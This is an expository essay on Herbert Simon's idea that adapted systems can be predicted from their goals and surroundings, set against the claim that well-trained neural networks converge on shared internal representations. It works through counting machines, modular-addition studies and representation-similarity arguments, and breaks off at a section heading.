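# Predictable behaviour and shared internal structure: two claims about well-adapted systems

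## What did Herbert Simon claim about adapted systems?

An adapted system is anything whose form suits it to some purpose in some surroundings. Clocks, bridges, birds and business firms are adapted systems, and so are the neural networks that label photographs or write text. An engineer or a biologist can take such a system apart to learn how it works, but people can also predict what it will do without looking inside. For example, they can tell where a watch's hands will be at noon without knowing how its movement works. Economists and psychologists have long asked how far this kind of prediction can go. Whether systems that succeed at the same task also become similar inside is a separate question, and research on neural networks has made it an active one.

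Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American who worked in economics, psychology and computer science, gave the standard account of how to predict a system's behaviour from the outside. He presented it in lectures at MIT in 1968 and published them the next year as *The Sciences of the Artificial*, now in its third edition (Simon, 1996). He first asks whether a science of designed things is possible. A stone has to fall, but a clock or a company is the way it is because purposes shaped it to its circumstances. It might have been quite different in other circumstances, so it is unclear what an empirical law about it could describe. Simon's answer, which he first reached while studying administration, was that much of such a system's behaviour follows from its purposes and circumstances, and that its own nature becomes visible where it fails to adapt perfectly.

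### Goal, inside and surroundings

According to Simon, whether a thing serves its purpose depends on the relation among its goal, its character and the environment it works in. A clock's goal is to tell time, and a mechanical clock's character is an arrangement of gears driven by a spring or a weight. A sundial is also a clock, but it is more useful in Phoenix than in Boston and useless during the Arctic winter. A ship's chronometer had to keep time on a rolling deck accurately enough for a navigator to work out the longitude, which required delicate properties that a clock on land doesn't need.

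Simon called the substance and organisation of an artifact its *inner environment*, and the surroundings in which it operates its *outer environment*. The artifact is the interface between them, and it serves its purpose if the inner environment suits the outer. The same distinction applies to things without a human maker. A theory of the airplane has to cover the engine, the atmosphere at different altitudes, and the movement of an airfoil through a gas, and a theory of the bird has the same three parts.

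The division is useful because an explanation can sometimes depend almost entirely on one side of it. Many Arctic animals have white fur, and the usual explanation is that predators and prey have trouble seeing white animals against snow. Someone looking at a snowy landscape could therefore predict the colour of its animals while knowing very little biology. Simon says they would need to assume only that the animals are often hostile to one another, use vision to guide their behaviour, and are adapted by natural selection or some similar process. He adds that economists reason the same way when they predict how a profit-maximising firm will respond to a sales tax.

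Simon states the general claim on page 8 of the third edition. An observer who knows a system's goals and its outer environment can "often" predict its behaviour, "with only minimal assumptions about the inner environment". A convenient name for this claim, though not Simon's own, is *predictive irrelevance*, meaning that the details of the inside do not matter for prediction. "Often" allows for cases where the method fails, some of which Simon describes a few pages later. "Minimal" does not mean "none", since the person who predicts white fur must at least know that the animals can see.

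Simon adds, as what he calls an instant corollary, that quite different inner environments often accomplish the same or similar goals in the same or similar outer environments. Airplanes and birds both fly, and dolphins and tuna both swim. Some clocks are driven by a falling weight and others by a battery, and engineers have built the same circuits from electrical relays and from transistors. Simon therefore links predictable behaviour with varied internal structure. If the goal and the surroundings largely determine what a successful system does, then systems that meet the goal will behave in roughly the same way whatever their internal structure, and an observer cannot infer that structure from the behaviour.

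Simon illustrates this with a counter. A device that counts to a thousand must have at least a thousand different states, hold each one, and move from any state to the next. A wheel with a notch at every twenty minutes of arc works, since a full circle of 21,600 minutes gives 1,080 notches. So does a row of ten two-way switches, which has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings. Both devices show the same count when they receive the same pulses, although one is mechanical and the other is a circuit.

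The match can also be mathematical. Simon notes that a damped spring and a damped electrical circuit obey the same second-order linear differential equation. For a spring with mass *m*, friction *c* and stiffness *k*, the displacement *x* follows *m·x″ + c·x′ + k·x = 0*. For a circuit with inductance *L*, resistance *R* and capacitance *C*, the charge *q* follows *L·q″ + R·q′ + q/C = 0*. With suitable values, either system can stand in for the other, and engineers have long used such substitutes to study systems that are hard to test directly.

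### Where the inside shows

Simon's most detailed example is a 1919 patent for an improved motor controller. The motor drives a planing machine, whose bed slides back and forth. Lugs on the bed strike a lever at each end of its travel, and the lever reverses the motor. The motor's pattern of behaviour over time therefore depends on the distance between the lugs, which is part of the outer environment. The patent describes the controller by function, as "reversing means" and "field-weakening means", and almost never by material. Simon writes that to predict the behaviour of a device like this, one need only ask how a rationally designed system would behave in the circumstances.

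Simon immediately qualifies this claim. A motor must obey electromagnetic and mechanical laws, and a task could easily require quicker reversals than it can make. Its behaviour will then depend partly on the task and partly on its own limiting properties, which "show through". A bridge in normal service is simply a fairly level surface for vehicles, but when it is overloaded, engineers learn about its materials. A taxing environment reveals specifically those aspects of the structure that were, in Simon's words, "chiefly instrumental in limiting performance". Engineers learn about the weakest member from a collapse, but may learn nothing more about the rest of the structure.

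Predictive irrelevance therefore holds only under some conditions. Simon speaks of an inner system that can attain its goals "in some range of environments", and the conditions in which a system does what its goal requires can be called its *range of adaptation*. An observer can predict the system's behaviour from its task within this range, but needs to know something about its machinery near the edge or outside. An observer who does not know where the edge is cannot be sure which case applies, and finding the edge may require some knowledge of the system's internal structure.

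### The ant and the person

In the third chapter, Simon extends the argument from machines to minds. He describes an ant walking home across a beach shaped by wind and waves. It has a general sense of where home is and deals with each obstacle as it comes, angling around a dune and detouring past a pebble. Its track looks irregular and hard to describe. A friend shown a drawing of it might think it was the path of a skier on a rocky slope or a boat sailing upwind among shoals. Simon concludes that the complexity of the track is in the surface of the beach, and that an ant, "viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple".

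Simon offers this as an empirical hypothesis, which could be tested by giving an artificial ant a few simple rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going around what it cannot cross, and seeing whether its path resembles the real one. The chemistry of the ant's cells is complex, but he thinks it has little bearing on the test, because an automaton built completely differently might reproduce the ant's gross behaviour.

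Simon then restates his claim about the ant with "human beings" in place of "an ant": people, viewed as behaving systems, are quite simple, and the apparent complexity of their behaviour over time largely reflects the environment they are in. He qualifies this hypothesis in two ways. He restricts the discussion to thinking and leaves out "glands and viscera", although he believed the hypothesis held for the whole person. He also proposes to treat a person's memory, with everything stored in it, mainly as part of the environment the person adapts to, and only secondarily as part of the person.

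Simon's evidence comes from puzzles and laboratory tasks. In one puzzle, the solver replaces letters with digits so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT is a correct sum, given that D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. A methodical solver who works from the right and drops an assignment as soon as it leads to a contradiction needs a search tree of only 68 branches. A cleverer solver deduces digits directly and hardly searches. For example, T must be 0, because 5 + 5 = 10. In the second column from the left, O + E gives O, so E must be 0 or 9, and 0 is already taken. Simon argues that once the solver has settled on a strategy, the course of the search depends on the structure of the problem, not on the solver's nervous system.

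Simon thought that behaviour reveals only a few facts about the inside of a system. People can repeat back about seven familiar items, but only about two if another task interrupts them. Fixing a new item in long-term memory takes roughly eight seconds. In the letter puzzle, people have difficulty mainly because they forget which assignments they have already made. These limits constrain human thinking as the strength of steel constrains the bridge. In *Models of Environment*, Miłkowski takes this to be why Simon kept modelling the insides of minds while insisting on the importance of surroundings. On Miłkowski's reading, the inner architecture constrains adaptation and stays the same from one environment to the next, so it helps explain behaviour in all of them.

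Simon's argument depends heavily on his decision to count memory as part of the environment, arguably more than he admits. He discusses at length Adriaan de Groot's chess experiments, in which masters who looked at a position from a real game for about five seconds could rebuild it almost without error, while weak players could place hardly any of the pieces. When the pieces were arranged at random, the masters did only marginally better than the weak players. Simon concludes that masters have no special gift of visual imagery and rely on a store of familiar relations among pieces. Most people would call that store an internal difference between players, but Simon assigns it to the environment and so can still claim that people are simple inside. As a result, anyone who wants to predict a master's performance must know what the master remembers, which is much more than the rules of chess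 and the wish to win.

Response times can also depend on internal structure. Suppose that someone memorises a three-by-three square of digits and then answers questions about it. Simon expected people to answer "what is to the right of 3?" much faster than "what is diagonally above and to the right of 3?". If memory held something like a photograph, the two should take about equally long, so he inferred that people store the square as a list of rows. The task alone is enough to predict the correct answers, but the delay gives information about how the memory is organised. How much of a system's internal structure one can ignore therefore depends on how finely one wants to predict its behaviour.

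### What Simon thought intelligent systems share

Simon thought that computers and minds had a good deal of structure in common, though his examples of the birds and the clocks might suggest otherwise. He observed as an empirical fact that almost all the computers people have designed have an active processor, a memory, and devices for input and output. They store programs as symbols and carry them out. They mostly do one thing at a time, and their few basic actions are to copy, move, store, erase, recode and compare symbols. He added that the human central nervous system appears to share these properties.

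Simon goes on from this to the *physical symbol system hypothesis*. For him, a symbol is a physical pattern, such as a chalk mark on a blackboard or a state in a computer's memory, that can combine with others into larger structures. A physical symbol system holds such structures and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. It also needs "windows on the world and hands", meaning ways to turn outside events into symbols and symbols into action. The hypothesis is that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Simon cites a 1976 paper he wrote with Allen Newell as a source for this material, so the passage in its present form was written after the first edition.

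If symbol processing is necessary for general intelligence, then everything capable of general intelligence has the same kind of organisation, whatever its parts. This claim about shared internal structure rests on different grounds from the claim about prediction. Simon treats it as an empirical proposition and does not derive it from the fact that brains and computers face similar tasks. Working programs that act intelligently are evidence that symbol processing is sufficient, and experiments that point to symbol processing in people make its necessity more plausible. The evidence for necessity was always weaker, since it amounted to the observation that the intelligent systems known at the time seemed to be symbol systems.

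The two positions are compatible because they concern different levels of description. Simon writes that when a computer is working properly, almost the only properties one can detect in its behaviour are organisational. It hardly matters whether the parts are relays, transistors or neurons, so long as each performs its function. He later argued, in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), that an explanation of thinking in terms of symbols is largely independent of one in terms of neurons, much as Mendel could work out a theory of heredity without knowing about chromosomes or DNA. Two systems can thus have the same organisation but be made of different materials, so saying that they have "the same structure inside" means little unless one specifies the level.

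### Neural networks as adapted systems

Simon wrote mostly about machines whose programs people had written by hand. A neural network is a different kind of program, which turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. For a network that labels photographs, the input is the brightness of every pixel and the output is a score for each possible label. A simple layer multiplies its input list *x* by a table of adjustable numbers *W*, called weights, adds another adjustable list *b*, and applies a fixed function *f* to each result, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer's output is *h = f(Wx + b)*. Stacking many such layers lets the network compute very complicated functions.

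People choose the network's architecture, which is the number and arrangement of its layers, but training sets the weights. The weights usually start at random values. The training program runs the network on examples, and a formula called the loss, *L*, measures how far the outputs fall short of what the designers want. The program then calculates how the loss would change if each weight *w* changed slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: *w ← w − η·∂L/∂w*, where *η* sets the size of the step. After many repetitions, the network may perform its task very well, even though nobody has written down how to do it.

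For any input, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called a *representation* of the input. (Simon used the word more strictly, for symbol structures that model the world.) The *readout* is the network's last step, which turns a representation into an output, often by computing a single weighted sum for each label. A network may represent two photographs of dogs with similar numbers, which makes it easy for the readout to assign both the same label.

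Training resembles adaptation closely enough for Simon's vocabulary to apply. The loss corresponds to the goal, the task and data make up the outer environment, and the architecture, weights and representations make up the inner one. Training plays the role that natural selection plays for the Arctic animals. The limits of adaptation carry over too, since a network trained only on daylight photographs may fail on photographs taken at night, and its errors there will depend on which features it learned to use. Simon's treatment of memory is harder to apply. A trained network has no separate memory store that could be counted as part of the environment, because the same weights hold what it has learned and do the processing. If everything learned counted as environment, the inner environment would contain little except the architecture.

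Work on these networks has led to another general claim, *representational convergence*, which holds that systems well adapted to the same tasks come to share internal structure. The best-known version is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. To test the claim, researchers have to record the internal activity of two networks and compare, for instance, which photographs each represents as similar, because the networks could produce the same outputs without sharing internal structure. The claim also goes further than the physical symbol system hypothesis. Simon expected intelligent systems to have the same kind of organisation, with processors, memories and symbols, but that leaves open what any of them stores about dogs or chairs. Under representational convergence, separately trained networks would group dogs and chairs in much the same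 way, even if their architectures differed and no one had designed them to agree.

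## Can either claim be true without the other?

Predictive irrelevance and representational convergence can each be true without the other. Predictive irrelevance relates a system's behaviour to its goal and outer environment, so it can hold of a single system, whereas representational convergence compares the internal structure of two or more systems. To see how one can be true without the other, we have to state both precisely enough for evidence to count against them.

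### Testable versions of the two claims

Predictive irrelevance depends on a goal, an outer environment and a range of adaptation. Let *A(x)* be the set of outputs that satisfy the goal for input *x*, and let *R* be the range. A system with outputs *s(x)* is adapted over *R* if *s(x)* belongs to *A(x)* for every *x* in *R*. If *A(x)* has a single member, as with "name the capital of France", all adapted systems give the same output, and an observer who knows the task can predict it. If *A(x)* has many members, as with "name a French town", the observer can predict only that the output will be one of them.

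This claim is empirical because it assumes that the system is adapted. The rest can sound like a tautology, since a system that does what its goal requires does what its goal requires. An observer has to assume adaptation without examining the system's inner workings, perhaps because training or natural selection shaped it, and then predict what it will do with inputs that nobody has tried. The claim fails for a system if people who also know its inner workings predict those outputs much better.

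Representational convergence requires at least two systems and a level of description, and neural networks can be described at several levels. Two networks match at the level of weights if their tables of adjustable numbers are the same. This standard is very strict, because swapping two units in a hidden layer (any layer between the input and the readout), along with all their connections, changes the table but leaves every output the same.

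Two networks match at the level of geometry if they arrange inputs in the same way. If *h₁(x)* and *h₂(x)* are their representations of *x*, then *|h₁(x) − h₁(y)| = c·|h₂(x) − h₂(y)|* for some constant *c* and all inputs *x* and *y*. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a photograph contains a wheel, that some simple function can recover from the representation. Networks match at the level of features if simple functions can recover the same properties from both. They match at the level of the algorithm if they carry out the same steps, even if they use different numbers.

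Two networks can match at one level of description and differ at another. All networks match at a coarse enough level, since they all have layers. A claim of convergence is therefore informative only if it specifies a level and systems that do a task well are more alike at that level than systems that do it badly.

Pocket calculators provide examples of all four combinations. Two calculators of the same model have the same circuits, and both show 144 for 12 × 12, as arithmetic predicts. Two calculators with different circuits also show 144, so their behaviour is predictable even though they don't share a structure. When asked to divide 1 by 3 and multiply the result by 3, some calculators show 0.9999999 instead of 1 because they keep a limited number of digits and drop the rest. Two calculators of such a model show the same wrong answer, so they share a structure but arithmetic does not predict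 their behaviour. If one calculator drops digits and a different model rounds them, the two differ inside and arithmetic fails to predict at least one of them. The same pair can therefore belong to different combinations for different calculations, because a calculation may fall inside or outside the pair's range of adaptation.

### Two machines that count

We can work out exactly what successful systems must share by using a simpler device. Suppose a machine reads a string of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time, and reports after each symbol whether the number of 1s so far is divisible by 3. One such machine has three states, 0, 1 and 2. It starts in state 0, moves to the next state (or from 2 back to 0) when it reads a 1, and stays where it is when it reads a 0. It reports "yes" in state 0 and "no" in the others. Another machine has six states, numbered 0 to 5, and steps through them in the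 same way. It reports "yes" in states 0 and 3.

| Number of 1s so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state machine | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Six-state machine | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Report of both | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |

The two machines' reports agree for strings of any length, because a number is divisible by 3 exactly when it leaves a remainder of 0 or 3 on division by 6. An observer who knows the task can therefore predict every report, but cannot tell from the reports which machine produced them. Internally, the six-state machine also stores whether the number of 1s is odd or even, since its state is even exactly when the count is. The three-state machine does not store this, because it is in state 0 after both three 1s and six.

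A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s shows how much all correct machines have in common. Two strings are equivalent if the correct report is the same for both, whatever symbols follow. The strings "1" and "11" are not equivalent, because adding another 1 makes the correct report "no" for the first and "yes" for the second. If the counts of 1s in two strings leave the same remainder on division by 3, any continuation adds the same number to both counts, so the remainders stay equal and the strings are equivalent. If the remainders differ, adding enough 1s to both strings will make one count a multiple of 3 but not the other, so the strings are not equivalent. The task therefore sorts all possible strings into exactly three classes, one for each remainder.

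Suppose two strings lead a correct machine to the same state. The machine will then give the same reports for both, whatever follows. Since its reports are correct, the two strings must be equivalent. A correct machine therefore cannot use one state for strings from different classes, so it needs at least three states.

If every state of a correct machine can be reached by some string, the machine therefore maps onto the three-state machine. For a state *q*, take any string that leads there, and let *φ(q)* be the remainder when that string's count is divided by 3. The choice of string makes no difference, because all strings that lead to *q* are equivalent. If reading a symbol takes the machine from *q* to *q′*, reading the same symbol takes the three-state machine from *φ(q)* to *φ(q′)*. The states *q* and *φ(q)* also give the same report, and all three remainders occur. For the six-state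 machine, *φ* sends 0 and 3 to 0, 1 and 4 to 1, and 2 and 5 to 2. If a correct machine has only three states, *φ* pairs them one to one with the states 0, 1 and 2, so it differs from the three-state machine only in the names of its states. The smallest machine is therefore unique "up to relabelling".

The three-state machine is a *minimal system*, one that makes only the internal distinctions its task requires. Every correct machine makes those distinctions, but correct machines can differ in any others they make. For example, another six-state machine could also store whether the number of 0s is odd or even. It would give the same reports as the six-state machine in the table, but the two would share only the remainder on division by 3.

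An observer can work out from the task what structure the machines share, without opening any of them. Simon reasoned this way when he remarked that a device counting to a thousand needs at least a thousand states. The result depends on the range of adaptation. If the strings never contained more than two 1s, a two-state machine would be enough, because the correct report would be "yes" until the first 1 arrived and "no" from then on. With strings that can contain more 1s, the machine has to distinguish one 1 from two.

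The proof also assumes that the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) considers machines that respond to actions with outputs and new states according to probabilities. In "predictive" machines, the last state, action and output determine the next state. Each behaviour still has a unique smallest predictive machine, but probabilistic machines in general may have no single smallest version.

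Cifuentes takes both facts from earlier work and asks what happens when two machines behave only approximately alike, as trained systems usually do. Under mild conditions, the smallest predictive machines for nearly identical behaviours also have nearly the same structure. But Cifuentes also constructs simple behaviours for which, if any kind of machine is allowed, different implementations do not map onto one another even approximately. We should therefore not expect every system that does a task correctly to share a core, as the counting machines do.

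### Same states, different geometry

Even minimal machines can differ in how they represent their states. Suppose a neural network implements the three-state machine and represents each state as a list of numbers. It could use the single numbers 0, 1 and 2, which are points on a line, or the lists (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which engineers call one-hot vectors because exactly one entry is 1. A simple readout can report correctly from either code. With the single numbers, it reports "yes" if the number is below 0.5, and with one-hot vectors, if the first entry is above 0.5.

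On the line, state 0 is 1 away from state 1 and 2 away from state 2, whereas every pair of one-hot vectors is √2 apart. Comparing distances would therefore reveal a difference between two networks with the same states, steps and reports. The theorem about machines determines which distinctions a correct system must draw, but not where the system places the states in its internal space.

Limits on the readout can narrow the choice of internal code. Suppose the task were to report whether the remainder is 1, and the readout could only compute a weighted sum and compare it with a threshold. The one-hot code would still work, but the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line would not, because no single threshold separates the middle point from both its neighbours.

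### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers have studied modular addition, a close relative of the counting task, in real networks. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number *p*, as when three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to do this with *p* = 59. A transformer is a network with an attention step, which computes how strongly each position in the input should draw on the others. These networks convert each integer into an embedding, an adjustable list of numbers, then score each of the 59 possible answers and output the one with the highest score.

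In many of the trained networks, the embeddings put the 59 integers around a circle, with the integer *t* at the angle *wt*, where *w = 2πk/59* for some whole number *k*. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described one way to add with such a circle, and Zhong and colleagues named this method the Clock. The network adds the angles of *a* and *b* and gives each candidate *c* the score *cos(w(a + b − c))*, which is largest when *c* is the correct sum. Adding angles from their coordinates requires multiplication, since *cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)*, and the attention step can multiply.

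Zhong and colleagues found that networks without adjustable attention used another method, which they named the Pizza. The network takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle, which is *cos(w(a − b)/2)·(cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))*. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which slice of the disc contains the midpoint. This requires no multiplication, only absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily. The score is *|cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c))*.

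The method works badly when *a* and *b* lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where the slices meet. The networks make up for this by using several circles with different values of *k*. When the researchers kept only one circle of a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent. It was 91.4 percent with three circles and 100 percent with all six.

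Both kinds of network always give the correct sum, so anyone who can add can predict their answers. The scores are less predictable. In a Pizza network, the score of the correct answer depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. Zhong and colleagues measured this by dividing the average spread of correct-answer scores among pairs with the same difference *a − b* by the spread among all pairs. This "distance irrelevance" was 0.17 for a typical Pizza network and 0.85 for a typical Clock. To predict which sums a little noise would make the network get wrong, one needs to know how it works inside, just as Simon needed a theory of memory to predict how long people take to answer.

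Which algorithm a network used depended on its architecture. When the researchers varied the strength of attention, they found a fairly sharp change from Pizza at low strengths to Clock at high ones. The change came at higher strengths in wider networks. Many networks used neither method. Only 34.31 percent of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, compared with between 6 and 12 percent of networks with two to four layers. The others arranged the integers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

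*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls a two-dimensional circle "a robust empirical regularity" of modular-addition studies, and cites Zhong and colleagues among its evidence. Their test required the four main directions of variation in the embeddings to match cosine waves almost perfectly, so a network with one good circle could fail it. Even so, the description seems too strong for a study in which most networks failed.

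Zhong and colleagues concluded that even simple learning problems can have surprisingly diverse solutions. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) replied in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm, meaning a general strategy that leaves the details open. For example, a program that searches a road network by visiting nearer junctions before more distant ones follows the same strategy however it stores its list of junctions.

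Their strategy is an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about whole numbers. Since 91 is 7 × 13, the remainders on division by 7 and 13 are enough to identify any number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder selects a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the answer is the one number in both cosets. Because 59 is prime, the same problem with 59 numbers does not split into smaller problems in this way.

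McCracken and colleagues found that the neurons in trained networks respond instead to approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together after a suitable reordering of the circle. A typical first-layer neuron computes roughly *cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + ψ)* for a single frequency *f*, where *n* is the modulus. Neurons that share a frequency narrow the answer to a neighbourhood, and several frequencies together identify it. The researchers prove that the number of random frequencies needed for a clear result grows only logarithmically with *n*. In most settings they tried, with ordinary layered networks and transformers of up to four layers, they could replace first-layer neurons with fitted waves of this form without losing accuracy.

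On this reply, networks converge on a strategy but can still differ in much of the detail below it. Two networks could follow the strategy without sharing a single frequency, or even using the same number of them. One-layer networks without trainable embeddings use every available frequency, which is 29 when *n* is 59, whereas the others use only a handful. The counting task alone forces every correct machine to draw the same three distinctions, but a correct adder does not have to follow this strategy, since a table listing all 3,481 sums would also work. If trained networks follow it, the reason must lie partly in how networks learn.

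Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then disputed the difference between Clock and Pizza in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They took a published network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues and examined all the first-layer neurons with the same frequency as a group. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation, and the inputs formed the disc associated with the Pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave a similar result. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

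One of their architectures, which receives the two embeddings side by side instead of combining them first, behaved differently. Its inputs formed a torus, the surface of a ring, with the coordinates *(cos θₐ, sin θₐ, cos θ_b, sin θ_b)*, where *θₐ* and *θ_b* are the angles of the two numbers. Adding the cosines together and the sines together flattens the torus into the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that networks in general may learn either a universal shape or a flattened version of one. The flattening here loses track of which number came first, which the torus preserves. Addition gives the same result in either order, so this distinction is optional, like the six-state machine's record of odd and even.

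Later work has not settled the matter. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 for every network in an experiment with several learning rules and *p* = 31, which puts them all firmly on the Clock side. This counts against the view that Clocks do not occur, but does not refute it. The scores of a torus network also depend very little on *a − b*, so a high value could indicate a torus, and even this detailed measurement of the outputs does not identify the algorithm.

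*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that quite different networks can succeed at modular addition. It constructs three idealised networks from different combinations of cosine and square waves. All three reach perfect accuracy as the hidden layer grows, with different margins between the correct answer and the rest. Modular addition is therefore a case of predictability without convergence in weights, frequencies or wave shape, though the networks may well have converged on the same general strategy.

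### Identical hidden layers, different answers

A network that labels photographs as "dog", "chair" or "boat" can illustrate the opposite case. Its hidden layers produce a representation *h*, and its readout computes three scores, *z = Uh*, where the table *U* has one row of weights for each label. Suppose we copy the network and reorder the rows of *U*, so that the copy outputs "chair" where the original outputs "dog", "boat" where the original outputs "chair", and "dog" where the original outputs "boat". The hidden layers of the two networks are identical, so any comparison between them will show a perfect match. Yet the networks give different labels to every photograph, so if the original is right 95 percent of the time, the copy can be right at most 5 percent of the time.

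One could object that neither claim was meant to cover the copy, because it is not adapted to the task. An example with two adapted networks avoids this objection. Suppose that each photograph shows both an animal and a piece of furniture, and that the goal is to name any object in it. The two networks have identical hidden layers, but one readout selects the animal and the other selects the furniture. Both networks satisfy the goal on every photograph, and their hidden layers have converged completely. An observer who knows only the task still cannot predict whether a network will answer "dog" or "chair", because *A(x)* has more than one member and the choice among them depends on the readout.

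The example also raises the question of what a shared representation represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on the philosophy of mind to argue that similar patterns of activity do not settle this. A pattern that usually occurs with dogs may also occur with a horse in poor light, and correlation alone does not establish that the pattern represents dogs and misrepresents the horse. On the accounts they favour, what a pattern represents depends partly on how later parts of the system use it. The same pattern leads to "dog" in the original network and to "chair" in the copy, so on such an account it might represent different things in the two. A defender of convergence could correctly reply that both networks still group the dog photographs together, but this is a claim about geometry rather than about what the patterns represent.

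The readout is part of the inner environment, so networks with different readouts do not match completely. Two networks that did would give the same outputs, and running either would predict the other's. But predictive irrelevance requires prediction from the task, and this would be prediction from a copy, which works equally well for two calculators that both show 0.9999999.

### Is learned content inside or outside?

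So far, everything within a network has counted as inner environment. Simon counted a person's memory mainly as part of the outer environment, and applying the same rule to networks would change what convergence means. Suppose two networks trained on the same photographs both represent dogs as similar to wolves. If learned content belongs to the inner environment, the networks have come to share inner structure. If it belongs to the outer environment, each contains a record of the same surroundings, and their resemblance is unsurprising, like that between two people who have learned the same poem.

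Simon places the boundary where it suits his question. For the business firm, he draws it "at the skin of the entrepreneur", so the firm's own factory counts as outside technology. In discussing thinking, he calls the study of learned techniques sociological rather than psychological, because it shows what people learn in a particular society. He warns readers not to confuse learned strategies with the built-in properties of the biological system. By this reasoning, researchers who found a circle in an adding network would learn more about addition than about neural networks.

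The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is close to this view in one respect. According to Landau and Keren, Huh and colleagues attribute convergence to a single underlying reality that capable models learn to approximate, not to technical properties of the models. Simon similarly explained the ant's track by the shape of the beach, though he was explaining behaviour rather than representations.

What a network learns depends on more than its environment. Zhong and colleagues trained networks on the same examples and found that changes in architecture and random starting weights led to different algorithms. The networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared all learned the same additions, but whether they formed a disc or a torus depended on how the architecture combined the two embeddings. Differences between networks with the same training data cannot simply be copied from the environment.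 Researchers can partly separate the effects of data and architecture by varying each while keeping the other fixed.

Counting learned content as part of the outside also makes prediction harder, as with Simon's chess masters, because the observer then has to know what the network has learned. The observer cannot always work this out from the training data, because the same data can lead to different results. In those cases the observer would have to inspect the network, which predictive irrelevance was supposed to make unnecessary.

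## When does a task force one internal structure?

The counting task alone determines which distinctions all correct machines share. Trained networks are harder to analyse, and a network that labels photographs can usually make many more distinctions than its labels require. Several researchers have nonetheless argued that a demanding task tightly constrains a network's internal structure. Each argument relies on an assumption linking what a network does to how it does it, and some of these assumptions are much more plausible than others for large networks.

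### Harder tasks, fewer solutions

In 2024, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed the *contravariance principle*, which holds that a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike. For example, many different devices can tell a black image from a white one, but far fewer can recognise a thousand kinds of object from any angle. Cao and Yamins meant the principle to explain why networks trained on hard visual tasks come to resemble the visual cortex. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) point out in *Contravariance Theory* that the original proposal gave no mathematical definition of difficulty or of the number of solutions.

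In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) describe three pressures towards convergence. The first is the number of tasks. They argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the choice. The second is capacity. If a best representation exists, a large network is more likely to be able to express it, whereas two small networks may learn different approximations. The third is a bias towards simplicity.

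More tasks leave fewer acceptable input-output functions, but a network can compute each function in many ways, so the argument from many tasks has a gap. Suppose the tasks leave only the absolute value function |*x*|, and let *r(t)* be *t* when *t* is positive and zero otherwise. One network computes *r(x) + r(−x)* with two hidden units. Another computes *2r(x) − r(x + 5) + r(−x − 5) + 5* with three. For *x* = 3 the second network gives 6 − 8 + 0 + 5 = 3, and for *x* = −7 it gives 0 − 0 + 2 + 5 = 7. The two networks agree on every number, so no further task of this kind could distinguish them, yet the second has units that switch on or off at −5 and the first has none. Extra capacity does not close the gap either, since only a network with room for a third unit can use the second method.

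Huh and colleagues concede that networks which learn the same mapping may still develop different representations. A network with a billion adjustable numbers could represent dogs quite differently from one with a million. Huh and colleagues expect representations to converge anyway because deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, a tendency they suppose grows with size. Some of this bias towards simplicity comes from deliberate penalties such as weight decay, which adds the squares of the weights to the loss. Some seems to arise from training even without a penalty.

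But a simple fit is a simple function, and both networks above compute the same function. The argument applies to internal structure only if the bias also favours simple ways of computing that function. Weight decay does this to some extent. Leaving out the added constants, the squares of the weights sum to 4 in the two-unit network and to at least 8 in the three-unit one, so the penalty favours the smaller network. However, it does not guarantee the smallest network, because splitting a unit into identical copies can leave the penalty unchanged. A unit that computes *r(x)* with an input weight and an output weight of 1 contributes 2 to the penalty. Two identical units with input and output weights of 1/√2 together compute *r(x)* and also contribute 2.

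Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, propose that a different pressure comes from having limited resources in changing conditions. A system that recognises cows by the grass behind them will need more and more exceptions as it meets cows on beaches and in barns. Representing the animal itself avoids those exceptions, which is a reason to expect brains and networks to track the same stable properties. The argument is conceptual, however, and does not establish how a system arranges those properties internally. Dittrich and Kinne expect brains to use sparser activity than artificial networks because brains are under more pressure to save energy.

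### Similarity as co-occurrence

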